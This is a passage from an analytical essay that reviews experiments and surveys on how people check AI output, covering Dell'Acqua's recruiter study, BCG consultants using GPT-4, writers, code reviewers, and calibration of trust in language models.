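| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the better AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence for Dell'Acqua's main finding comes from the 10-point scale, where the p-value was 0.06, or 0.05 after he also adjusted for experience and for accuracy in the first four rounds.

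That scale combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, rated from 1 to 5. A correct decision scored from 6 up to 10 as confidence rose, and a wrong one from 5 down to 1. Since about three-quarters of the decisions were correct, a group could raise its average just by being more confident in every decision. One more step of confidence on each would add about half a point, and the gap between the two groups was only 0.21. Dell'Acqua registered both measures before the experiment, so he did not choose the scale to suit the results. Still, the difference may reflect the recruiters' confidence more than their judgment.

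In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because both groups with imperfect AI did better on average than the group without any. The weaker AI's advantage was 3.1 percentage points and statistically significant. The better AI's was 2.1 points and not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the better AI improved decisions, though there is no sign that it made them worse.

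Recruiters with the better AI went against its advice in about a quarter of decisions. The weaker AI's advantage over no AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second. These results don't support the claims in a Big Think extract from the book that recruiters with the better AI followed it blindly and that those with the weaker AI improved over time.

The figures for time don't quite show recruiters losing attention either. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and opened about as many sections of it. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer than those with none. The model doesn't predict this pattern, because in it a recruiter without AI investigates every candidate, so any useful AI should reduce effort. Perhaps people with the weaker AI spent the extra time working out whether to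 believe it. The experiment does show that people told to expect more mistakes spend longer on each case than people told to expect fewer.

Dell'Acqua also tries to connect time, obedience and accuracy, and estimates that recruiters with the better AI lost accuracy because they followed its advice more often. This estimate is only marginally significant on the 10-point scale and not significant for correct decisions. It also assumes that the AI's quality affects accuracy only through how often people follow it, which is hard to accept because a better AI also gives better answers to the people who follow it.

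### What experience did for the recruiters

Dell'Acqua counted recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience in recruiting, and 72% did. This self-rating may partly measure confidence. The table shows the change in correct decisions, in percentage points, compared with recruiters of similar experience who had no AI.

| | Correct without AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Perfect AI |
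|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 73.2% | +3.1 | +1.0 | +10.9 |
| Less experienced | 69.9% | +0.4 | +2.5 | +16.8 |

Experienced recruiters accounted for nearly all of the gain from the weaker AI. With the better AI and the perfect AI, they gained less than inexperienced recruiters, which Dell'Acqua reports as worse performance. But they started from a higher level, so they still made slightly more correct decisions with the better AI, about 74% compared with 72%. They made fewer only with the perfect AI, 84% compared with 87%.

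Dell'Acqua argues that experienced recruiters are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. With the perfect AI, every rejection was a mistake, so the rejection rate measures the harm directly. Experienced recruiters rejected about 16% of its recommendations and less experienced ones about 13%, so at least part of the effect of experience was a greater readiness to reject advice. Dell'Acqua does not report how often each group rejected right and wrong advice from the imperfect AIs, so we can't tell how much of the rest came from being better at telling the two apart.

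Experienced recruiters don't seem to have tried much harder than less experienced ones. With the weaker AI, they spent 10.9 seconds more per application than similar recruiters without AI, and less experienced recruiters spent 9.2 seconds more. If the experienced recruiters' larger gain was real, it probably came from how they used the time.

The 30% of recruiters who reported experience with AI advice in recruiting showed a similar pattern. They gained 4.6 points with the weaker AI, 0.6 with the better one and 7.9 with the perfect one, while the others gained 1.9, 2.3 and 14.3. Here effort did differ. The weaker AI added 16 seconds per application for recruiters with AI experience and seven for the others.

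These comparisons rest on small groups, since only 49 of the recruiters counted as less experienced in recruiting, or about 12 in each of the four groups. The gap between +3.1 and +0.4 is smaller than the uncertainty around it, and so are the gaps for the better AI. Even the six-point gap with the perfect AI is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The experiment is weak evidence that experience has an effect, though it is a reason to look for one elsewhere.

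### Would the AI have done better alone?

The better AI was right about 85% of the time, yet recruiters who had its advice were right only 74% of the time. Dell'Acqua hardly discusses this gap. In his blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) argues that the recruiters relied on the AI too little and that the remedy is to remove them. The weaker AI would have done about as well without them, and the better AI would have done much better.

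Recruiters overruled the better AI in about 26 of every 100 decisions. Because these were yes-or-no questions, each overruling either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Overall, the recruiters' changes lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%, so they must have corrected about eight mistakes and introduced about 18. With the weaker AI, they corrected roughly as many mistakes as they introduced.

(The 53% agreement with the weaker AI is puzzling. Two people who each judge 75% of applications correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 62% of them without ever speaking. The recruiters could see the AI's advice and agreed with it less often than that. Dell'Acqua offers no explanation, so it would be risky to calculate hit rates for the weaker AI from these averages.)

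Dell'Acqua's paper predates Collins's objection but suggests a possible reply. Companies have good reasons to keep a recruiter involved. Employees often have information about a job that a machine lacks, and a person might notice when applicants tailor their CVs to get past screening software. Neither reason applies to the experiment. The recruiters had no inside knowledge of the job beyond the instruction to look for mathematical ability, and the applications came from survey records that nobody had written to fool an algorithm.

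Collins is therefore right about this task. The warning from the model applies to people who would find the truth if they looked, but unaided recruiters got 28% of their decisions wrong even after looking. The warning applies better to the consultant with the heat-pump report, who can look up the growth figure. The recruiters' experiment is a poor test for that kind of work because looking harder barely helps in the recruiters' task.

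In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This supports the effort account more directly than the recruiters' results do, because it concerns the AI's confidence in particular cases rather than one description of the whole system. Even so, participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own judgement.

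The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the prediction. On that evidence, Collins's advice is sound for the confident cases but goes too far for the uncertain ones, where human judgement was still valuable. Dividing cases this way also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and the even tone of a language model's text doesn't indicate how accurate it is.

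Collins also questions what caused the difference between the groups. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker AI had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that people react much to the difference between 75% and 85%, and suspects that any effect came from the wording. The practice rounds could not have taught recruiters much about their AI's real quality, because in eight applications an AI that is right 85% of the time makes about one mistake on average, and one that is right 75% of the time makes two.

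If Collins is right, a company could keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without making the AI worse. This experiment can't show whether he is right, because no group got the better AI with the weaker AI's description. He expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate but is more hopeful about the difference in time, which is reasonable given the p-values.

The paper does not appear to have been published in a journal. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a look back at the study from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites it as a 2022 working paper. It also calls the results "clear and striking", a description that fits the ten extra seconds much better than the accuracy figures.

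### Writers who barely edited

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, reports and delicate emails, in January and February 2023. Each person did two tasks, and half of them could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for the second. Professionals in the same fields graded the results without knowing who had used it. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

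People edited the text very little. Of those with access to ChatGPT, 33% reported submitting its first output unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but after pasting in a large block of text they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average, and most of them for two minutes or less. Much of the editing was minor, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. The unedited share was 68% in Noy and Zhang's March 2023 draft, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but in both versions people handed over most of the work.

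People who used ChatGPT got no better grades than its raw output did, and those who spent longer on the text after pasting it in got no better grades than those who spent less. Participants who could earn an extra $3 for a high grade saved just as much time as the rest. If editing doesn't improve the grade, a worker has no reason to edit, so leaving the text alone isn't necessarily overreliance. The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model would behave the same way.

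The tasks did not require precise facts, so the grades could not show what the writers might have missed. Noy and Zhang explain that they left out factual accuracy because it would have made the tasks artificial or the grading too expensive. A writer loses nothing in this experiment by submitting a pleasant email unread, but the same habit would leave the invented survey in a market report. The experiment also used only one AI, so it can't show whether people edit less as the AI improves.

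### Developers with twice as much to review

Software companies record who checked what, so they are a good place to look for a decline in checking. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

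Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment held steady at about half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

This seems to fit the effort account, since the AI models improved considerably during those months. But the amount of code per reviewer also doubled, so reviewers may have skimmed for lack of time. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. This suggests that reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more work, which could happen without anyone becoming more trusting. The distinction matters to managers because hiring more reviewers would help if reviewers are short of time, but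 not if they see no point in looking.

A comparison within the company counts against the simplest form of the effort account, that people approve AI's work with little checking. He and colleagues compared AI-written and other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the target was announced, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Reviewers who looked at AI code seem to have checked it at least as carefully as other code. The changes the company labelled as AI-written may have differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

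Less human checking did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after He and colleagues adjusted for how busy the authors were. But changes are undone only when somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They claim only to have found no sudden fall in quality. Automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found.

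Evidence from other software projects is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use got human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for much of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers skip some AI-generated code and go through more rounds on the rest.

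Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how often their AI was right. Developers and consultants seldom have such a figure, so they have to decide whether to check the AI's work based on how much they trust it. Researchers have mostly tried to measure that trust by asking people about it.

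## Confidence in the AI, confidence in oneself, and the decision to check

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They asked the workers how far they trusted AI with particular tasks at work and whether they had thought critically while using it. They found participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All the participants reported using AI tools at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35.

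Each participant described three occasions when they had used AI, which gave 936 usable examples, from a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics to code for a web application. For each one, they said whether they had done any critical thinking and rated how much effort six kinds of thinking had taken, from −2 (much less than without AI) to +2 (much more). The six come from Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of educational goals.

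Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. The table shows how much each outcome changes with one extra point of confidence, adjusting for the other ratings, the type of task and personal characteristics such as age. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

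| Outcome | Confidence in the AI | Confidence in doing the task oneself | Confidence in evaluating the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking happened (log odds) | −0.69* | 0.26* | 0.31* |
| Effort of recalling facts (knowledge) | −0.11* | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Effort of organising ideas (comprehension) | −0.13* | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Effort of solving problems (application) | −0.09 | 0.08* | −0.06 |
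| Effort of breaking down a problem (analysis) | −0.15* | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Effort of putting ideas together (synthesis) | −0.12* | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effort of judging quality (evaluation) | −0.23* | 0.10* | −0.01 |

A coefficient of −0.69 means that each extra point of confidence in the AI halves the odds of critical thinking. Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. From that baseline, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower the chance of critical thinking to about 42%. One more point of confidence in doing the task themselves would raise it from 59% to 65%, and one more in evaluating the output would raise it to 66%. The evidence is much stronger for confidence in the AI (p < 0.001) than for the other two (p = 0.026 and 0.046).

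The effects on effort are small. Between the lowest and highest confidence in the AI, the effort of evaluation falls by about 0.9 steps on the five-step scale. People said that AI reduced the effort of evaluation in 55% of examples, compared with 69% to 79% for the other five activities. They said it increased the effort in 16% of examples, about three times as often as for any other activity.

General trust in AI did not predict whether people thought critically once the analysis included their confidence in AI for the specific task. Asking employees whether they trust AI may therefore reveal little about what they will check, because they may trust it to correct grammar but not to find relevant laws.

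### The reasons people gave for not checking

Lee and colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers in their own words. The most common reason for not thinking critically, mentioned by 83 of the 319 participants, was that they trusted or relied on the AI. Another 55 considered the task trivial, such as writing a social media post. Lee and colleagues describe these as problems of awareness, because the person saw no need to check. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional "just never thought about it".

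*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People normally slow down and check when something feels difficult, and an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling. The review finds this especially likely among novices.

Forty-four other people saw a reason to check but said they had too little time. A sales representative explained, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job." Eleven said that checking was not their job. One used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left verification to another part of the team, which is reasonable as long as those colleagues do not assume the writer has already checked.

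A further 58 people had trouble checking the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject. Another 72 struggled to improve an answer even after they found it inadequate. One participant got negative feedback from colleagues on a document that ChatGPT had helped write, and still did not know how to improve it.

Domain expertise would help most with these last two problems. It doesn't help someone who has a sales quota to meet, and an expert who considers a task trivial may skip the check just as a beginner would.

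Of the people who checked the AI's answer, 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 23 described looking at the sources the AI had cited, though more may have checked those without mentioning it. Looking up a cited source is the check that would expose the invented survey in the heat-pump report.

### What the answers leave open

"Critical thinking" in this survey covers much more than looking for errors. Some participants counted rewriting a prompt or making an email sound less like AI, so a person could report critical thinking without having checked any facts.

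Before the questions began, Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, to help them recognise it in their own work. The examples may also have encouraged participants to report more of it, so the 59% is probably too high. But the examples don't readily explain why participants reported less critical thinking on tasks where they trusted the AI more.

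The answers also depend on memory and self-knowledge. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less work with less critical thinking. People can misjudge even how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use it on 33% of a set of tasks but used it on 47%. The times Dell'Acqua recorded in the recruiters' experiment are firmer evidence that people put in less effort when they expect fewer mistakes.

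Each person answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether confidence in the AI caused people to think less. Thinking critically could instead have lowered their confidence. One lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws noticed that it "tends to make up information". Someone who learned this by checking would report both critical thinking and low confidence in the AI. The coefficients also mix differences between people with differences between one person's tasks, so part of the halving may reflect how people who trust AI differ from those who don't.

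Later surveys have not settled the matter. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) tests whether people's belief in their ability to use the tool, their confidence, and their reflective engagement with its output together explain critical thinking in academic work, and describes the way these factors combine as still underexamined. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did measure performance, by giving survey participants a set of reasoning problems. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36), while seeing AI as efficient was not as strongly linked to scores. However, impatient people may be worse at such reasoning problems with or without AI, and the problems contained no AI output to check.

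Lee and colleagues planted no errors either, so nobody knows whether the unchecked work contained mistakes. Checking less may have been the right decision, as it can be in Dell'Acqua's model when the AI is accurate. The negative coefficient reflects good judgement if people trust AI most on the tasks where it is most accurate, but overreliance if they trust it most where its text is smoothest. To find out which, researchers have to compare people's confidence in the AI with how often it is right.

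### How well confidence in an AI follows its accuracy

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, made that comparison with 301 people. For each of 40 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

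Users normally don't see the probability that a language model calculates for each possible answer. Steyvers and colleagues treated this probability as the model's confidence and compared it with people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be correct, using two measures. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If it is perfect, answers rated 80% likely to be correct are correct 80% of the time. *Discrimination*, their word for discernment, is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A person who rates every answer 80% likely to be correct is perfectly calibrated if the AI is right 80% of the time, but can't tell from those ratings which answers to check.

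The measure of discrimination was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | People's AUC | Model's own AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

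If the two groups of answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, less than half the discernment of Reviewer B, the weakest of the three invented reviewers in the earlier example. The models' own figures correspond to a d′ of 0.9 to 1.1. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

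People also thought the AI was right more often than it was. With GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the full range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone used to a more accurate AI would overestimate the models here. But this doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on whether people were more confident in the correct answers than in the wrong ones.

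In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer (for GPT-3.5, a median of 115 words rather than 34). The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across all the exam-question experiments, people kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them did not know the subjects well enough to do better.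 With a warning, they could know which answers to doubt, but the experiment gave them no way to look up the right ones.

Newer research suggests that a model's confidence, even if reported faithfully, would be only a moderately good guide to whether its answer is right. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 across methods, models and tasks. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

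### How well people judge their own work with AI

People at work usually have to judge a finished product that is partly theirs. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), using 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. (The figures here come from the preprint; a journal published the paper in 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.) In the first study, 246 people worked through the problems with ChatGPT-4o, which they had to consult at least once per problem, and then estimated how many they had got right.

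Participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study solved about 9.5 of the same problems without AI, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

Participants guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, about four more than it did. That error could by itself explain why they overestimated the joint result. They also guessed that they would have solved 11.6 without help, about two more than the people in the earlier study had solved. So they overrated both the AI and themselves, but they were right that the AI was better at the task.

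Because the AI was better, relying on it helped. The 145 people who described simply trusting ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average, while the 53 who described working out an answer first and using ChatGPT to verify it solved 10.5. (These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the published averages for all the types of user imply an overall average of 12.5 rather than 13.0.) By the standard of Lee and colleagues' survey, the people who worked out an answer first did more critical thinking.

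The second study is evidence against the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues recruited groups with and without AI and promised extra money for an accurate estimate.

| | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's scores, but the groups with and without AI overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Their confidence in individual answers was also a similarly poor guide to whether those answers were correct, with an AUC of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without.

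Even the overestimation doesn't appear in every task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question final test. On average, they underestimated it in all five conditions, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI and no other help. The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant.

Without AI, people who score badly usually overestimate themselves more than people who score well, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found no such effect in their statistical model of people who used AI, only a general tendency to overestimate. They suggest that AI may have made people about equally skilled and equally unaware of how they had done. In the raw figures, the lowest scorers still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7, though someone who solves 16 of 20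 problems has less room to overestimate.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked AI users to rate their own knowledge of AI. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, but they did not solve more problems. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news page from the Finnish research institute HIIT, one of the researchers says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That claim is too strong, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people and doesn't establish a cause. Since participants rated their own knowledge, people who overrate themselves in general would produce the same correlation. The correlation also doesn't show how teaching people about AI would affect their judgement.

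### Confidence without knowledge

Lee and colleagues suggest that building workers' domain expertise, and the self-confidence that comes with it, might lead to more critical thinking. They measured only self-confidence, by asking people how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, and did not test whether they could. They acknowledge that confidence can differ from expertise. On the logic problems, even people working without AI and offered money for accuracy thought they had solved 40% more problems than they had.

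Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people who felt knowledgeable were better judges of AI. For each of ten subjects, participants estimated how well they would do on questions like those they had seen. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for those who expected to get more than half right and 0.579 for the rest. There was no evidence of a real difference, and the two groups' calibration was almost identical. But few of these participants were likely to have been experts, since people without specialised knowledge get about 35% of similar questions right, and guessing gives 25%. The result therefore shows that feeling knowledgeable is a poor substitute for expertise in judging AI, but not that expertise itself is useless.

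*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that people who overrate their own competence may also rely too little on AI. It cites earlier research in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a subject reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less, so reported trust may not match behavior. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), less competent participants were more likely to underestimate the AI and made fewer correct decisions with confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found overestimation instead, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the task and the AI.

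A confident person without expertise would report high self-confidence and plenty of critical thinking in Lee and colleagues' survey. But their confidence might only make them more willing to reject the AI's work, without making them any better at judging it.

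## When a wrong answer looks right: the consultants' experiment

Few of the people in those surveys and experiments had shown that they could do the task well without AI. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have had to show this to get hired. The firm hires about 1% of applicants and screens them partly with business cases, in which a candidate studies information about a company and recommends what it should do.

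In May and June 2023, 758 BCG consultants took part in an experiment with GPT-4, the most capable AI model then available. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on one set of tasks and made them more likely to get the answer wrong on another. Dell'Acqua also ran the recruiters' experiment. The study circulated as a working paper from September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

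The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem about as hard but that it does badly. People usually judge how hard a task will be for someone else by how hard it is for them. This misleads them about AI, because two tasks that take a consultant equal effort can fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to work on a second, similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to use it. Of the 758 consultants, 385 worked on developing a new product and 373 on a business case. They had reason to try hard, because taking part seriously counted towards their annual bonus and supervisors learned who had finished in the top 20%.

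The product developers had 18 tasks, all about inventing a shoe for a neglected market. They thought up ideas, divided the market into segments, and wrote slogans, memos and a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The average grade was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 plus the overview. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished more of the tasks and reached the last one in about a quarter less time. Those who had scored in the lower half on the baseline task gained the most.

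### The brand case

The business case concerned Kleding, an invented company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. The chief executive wanted revenue to grow but could invest in only one brand. Each consultant got a spreadsheet of the brands' financial results and notes from interviews with people inside the company. Within an hour, they had to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, gave reasons for the choice and suggested how to improve that brand.

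The designers made the spreadsheet look complete, so a consultant who reads only the figures can pick a brand and see no sign that anything is missing. But the interviews contain details that change what the figures mean, and a consultant who reads them carefully can work out the right brand. The designers also tested the case to make sure that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong even with the instructions, the figures and the interviews.

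In the heat-pump report, the equivalent would be a sales table that makes one product look like the obvious investment, and a remark halfway through an interview that the subsidy behind those sales ends next spring. Every figure in the table is correct, so a reviewer who checks them against the source finds nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to read the interview and connect the remark to the sales figures.

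| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Named the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The abstract says that consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to be right. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* correctly gives the drop as 19 percentage points, the gap between 84.5% for consultants without AI and the 65% average of the two AI groups. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, gives the same loss in relative terms, as 23%. The share of consultants who got the answer wrong more than doubled with AI, from 15.5% to about 35%.

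This case tests careless checking better than the recruiters' task, where looking harder barely helped, because most of the consultants could have found the right brand by themselves. Assuming GPT-4 helped nobody who would otherwise have failed, then among consultants who would have been right without it, it misled about one in six of those given only GPT-4 and 29% of those who also got the overview.

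Even so, most consultants with GPT-4 named the right brand. Candelon and colleagues write that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers "did not challenge its output". That can't be true of all of them, since 60% of that group got the case right. Some may have ignored GPT-4's answer. Others may have prompted it to think the problem through, which could also produce the right answer. Some of those who got the case wrong may also have questioned GPT-4's answer but found its reply convincing.

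The time saved is also hard to interpret. Consultants with GPT-4 took 18% less time than those without it, and those who also got the overview took 30% less. They may have spent less time on the interviews, or they may have read them just as carefully and saved several minutes on writing, since the task involved writing several hundred words, which GPT-4 does in seconds.

### What the overview did

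The overview lasted about 30 minutes. According to Candelon and colleagues, it explained good ways to use GPT-4, demonstrated them on a sample task, and let consultants practise on the baseline case they had just finished. Those about to work on the brand case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were told not to rely on it heavily for such problems.

These consultants were right less often than those who had GPT-4 without the overview, 60% compared with 70.6%. Candelon and colleagues call this "considerably worse", but the evidence that the overview did harm is weak, with a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10 depending on what the analysis adjusts for. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a harm of 22 percentage points to a benefit of about one, which is good evidence that the overview didn't help much.

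The effect on time is much clearer. After adjusting for how quickly people had worked on the baseline case and for personal characteristics, the overview group took about 11 minutes less than consultants without AI, and the group with GPT-4 alone took about five minutes less. The difference between the two AI groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. A simpler possibility is that half an hour of instruction and practice made GPT-4 easier to use, and that this outweighed the training's warning against using it. If GPT-4 did well on the practice case, that would have further undermined the warning. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group got the warning alone. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, recommends an onboarding phase in which employees find out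 where AI works well and get feedback on their performance, according to MIT Sloan. The training offered less than this, so its poor result doesn't count against her recommendation.

### Wrong recommendations that read well

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had graders score each note from 1 to 10 for how clear, persuasive and coherent its reasoning was. Some graders were BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment, and others were business students with grading experience. The graders did not know which brand was right.

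Graders gave notes written without AI an average score of 5.9 and those written with GPT-4 a 6.9. The group given both GPT-4 and the overview had the fewest right answers, but graders found its notes the most convincing, with an average score of 7.3.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues then looked separately at notes that named the right brand and notes that named the wrong one. The table's figures for the AI groups are approximate because they were calculated by adding the paper's estimated effects of AI to the averages for consultants without it.

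| | Wrong brand | Right brand |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Wrong notes written with AI scored about a point higher than right notes written without it. Among the notes written with AI, wrong ones scored almost as high as right ones (about 6.9 and 7.0 with the two AI groups combined).

Candelon and colleagues heard informally from many participants that GPT-4's reasons were very convincing. They point out that GPT-4 made its recommendation first and generated its reasons afterwards. A consultant who reasons from the evidence to a brand may struggle to argue for the wrong one, and the weak argument gives readers a clue that the choice is wrong. A language model can write a good argument for any of the three brands, so readers don't get that clue.

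The graders judged how coherent each argument was, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes, so their scores don't show that they missed any. An argument can be coherent even if it starts from a misread table. Consultants also had to suggest ways to improve the brand they chose, and the marking scheme gave credit for detailed, practical suggestions, so a note could deserve some of its high score even though it recommended the wrong investment.

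This is still a problem for a manager who reviews such notes and judges the analysis by the quality of the argument. In signal detection terms, the quality of the argument could separate wrong notes from right ones with a d′ of about 0.3 when consultants worked without AI and close to 0 when they used it, compared with 0.84 for the invented Reviewer B. The 0.3 is very uncertain because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, but even at that value the quality of the argument was a poor guide.

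The manager would do much better by solving the case before reading the note. Suppose the manager is as accurate as the consultants who worked without AI, makes mistakes unrelated to theirs, and questions any note that names a different brand. The manager would then question 15.5% of the right notes and at least 84.5% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.0, nearly as high as Reviewer A's.

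This check takes longer than the AI saved unless the manager can skip most of the work. The consultants without AI needed 38 minutes, including the writing, and GPT-4 saved its users between seven and 12 minutes. A quicker check would be to read only the interviews and ask the writer how each important remark affects the figures. That might catch this particular mistake, but only if the manager suspects that the interviews matter.

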